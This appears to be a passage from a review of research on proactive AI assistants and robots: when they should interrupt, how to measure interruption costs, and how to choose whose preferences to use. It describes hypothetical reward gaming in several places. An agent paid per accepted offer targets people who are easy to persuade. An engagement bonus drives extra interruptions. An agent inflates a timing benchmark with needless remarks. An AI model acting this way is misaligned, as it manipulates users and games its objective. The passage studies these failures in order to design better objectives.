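An agent that earns a point for each accepted offer would learn to make offers when people are likely to say yes, such as when they are on the sofa. It would look considerate because people would rarely turn it down. *Proactive Service Agents* warns that high acceptance may come from choosing people who are easy to persuade or from using persuasive defaults. Designers could reduce the problem by recording whether people later undo or correct what they accepted, but that misses people who are annoyed and don't bother to undo anything.

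An accepted offer may also make no difference, as when someone says "yes, thanks" to a reminder about an umbrella already in their hand. The survey therefore recommends measuring how much an agent helps compared with staying silent, minus the disturbance it causes. It mentions research in which a system predicted failures accurately but made overall results worse, because stepping in can damage work that would have succeeded.

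Records of past behavior can't show all of this, because the agent changes what people do. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) argues that a faithful test of a proactive agent must let the agent interact with real or simulated users.

### Whose preferences?

The company that trains an assistant may have its own reasons to want more contact with users. Suppose an offer is worth 1 point to the user but carries an interruption penalty of 2 points. The total is −1, so the assistant should stay silent. If the company adds a bonus of 1.5 points for each contact, the total rises to 0.5 and the assistant speaks. The bonus has the same effect as cutting the penalty to 0.5 points, even though the full penalty is still in the objective. *Proactive Service Agents* says that engagement, like trust and acceptance, should be interpreted rather than automatically maximised as a reward.

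This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any particular company trains its assistant this way. Companies also have a reason for restraint because, as Siegler pointed out, people may turn off an assistant that annoys them. But that only discourages a company from annoying people so much that they leave. Many people will put up with more interruptions than they would choose, especially if the assistant is useful in other ways.

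Even a company with no such motive has to decide whose preferences to use. In the laundry example, someone whose weight for disturbance is 0.5 would want the robot to go in at once, and someone whose weight is 4 would want it to leave the basket by the door. If the robot uses their average weight, 2.25, it waits and then goes in, which neither of them would have chosen. The mock hospital study found a similar split, with almost equal numbers preferring the robot that followed them and the robot that stood back.

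An average is still a reasonable place to start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who knows the range of customers but not which one will buy the robot. The robot should begin with the full range and narrow that range as it learns about its owner. It would then be more cautious in its first week, when it knows least.

Asking people for their preferences doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) examined a trial of an app that encouraged people to brush their teeth. The app timed its prompts by when people said they brushed, but they often brushed at quite different times. Some prompts came after people had already brushed, and when people brushed after a prompt, the average delay was 2.2 hours. A setting chosen on the first day may be a poor guide to what someone does, so an assistant should compare the setting with the person's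 behavior and perhaps suggest a change.

### The missing outcome

Researchers can measure tooth brushing, but *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of always-on assistants, argues that general-purpose assistants have no shared, validated reward to train on. Mobile-health researchers can check their randomised prompts against a short-term outcome they have already validated, such as steps walked. There is no comparable outcome for an assistant that might mention a cheaper television, a hot pan or a friend's birthday.

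An traces part of the problem to two groups of researchers who have rarely cited each other. From 1999 to 2017, people studying interruptibility worked out how to measure the downsides of interruptions, but had no assistant capable of much useful work. Since 2024, others have built capable agents and separately rediscovered some of those downsides. Some penalize false alarms, for example, and others consider mental load, bad manners or computing time. According to An, nobody has yet combined these factors.

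The survey proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruptions. An tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of labels generated for the purpose, and the scores differed between the reference strategies, which shows that they respond to differences in timing. Finding out whether people would prefer the assistant with the best score would need a study of people living with different assistants.

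*Proactive Service Agents* found few studies of that kind. Of the 13 datasets and studies it compares in detail, 11 measured no outcomes for people, and the other two measured only short sessions. One of those two followed 1,508 students' use of an assistant over a semester, but it didn't link each student's sessions, so it couldn't show whether anyone became more annoyed or learned more over time. The survey recommends randomising prompts where this is safe and following the same people for longer.

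### Which findings could go into an objective now

Some measurements are good enough to give an agent a starting point, if it can adjust to the person afterwards.

| Measurement | Possible use in the objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions between steps disrupt people less than those midway | A lower I at the end of a step | Mostly from short computer tasks |
| What people would pay to avoid an alert | A value for I in money | People may predict their annoyance badly |
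| The distance at which someone stops a robot | The point at which C begins | Varies with the robot, the person and the job |
| How long help remains useful | A lower B for early or late help | Doesn't measure disturbance |

It has become easier to score how the usefulness of help changes over time. *FLUID* (2026), a study of spoken guidance for people doing a task, gives each piece of help its own time window. The window opens when the person finishes speaking or first shows a need, and closes when the help would no longer be useful. Help inside the window is scored on its timing, and missing or badly mistimed help gets zero. The researchers checked the windows with people, separately from the quality of the help. *ProActor* (2026) trains task-scheduling agents using whole windows rather than a single correct moment.

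*FLUID*'s timing score is an average over the help that people needed, so an agent could get a perfect score while making 20 unnecessary remarks. A designer who trained an agent on this score would have to add a penalty for such remarks. *When2Talk* (2026) compares a car's voice assistant that speaks whenever something happens with one that can speak at once, speak later or stay silent. Both use the same words when they speak, so the comparison is useful for finding out how much passengers value silence.

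Other harms are real but too poorly measured to be given a weight. Nobody knows how the extra stress in the inbox experiment would change over a year with an assistant at home. Override rates in hospitals can't show how many unnecessary messages it takes before a person ignores an important one. Pupil size and fidgeting are unreliable signs of discomfort. There is also no accepted way to combine the disturbance to several people in a room, or to value a conversation that a robot did not interrupt.

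An agent will ignore the disturbance it causes if designers leave that out of the objective, and it may learn to exploit the error if they guess a weight for it. Until someone measures disturbance better, it seems safer to handle it with limits that residents set, such as no unrequested speech after nine in the evening, no robot in the living room when there are guests, and a stop command that always works.
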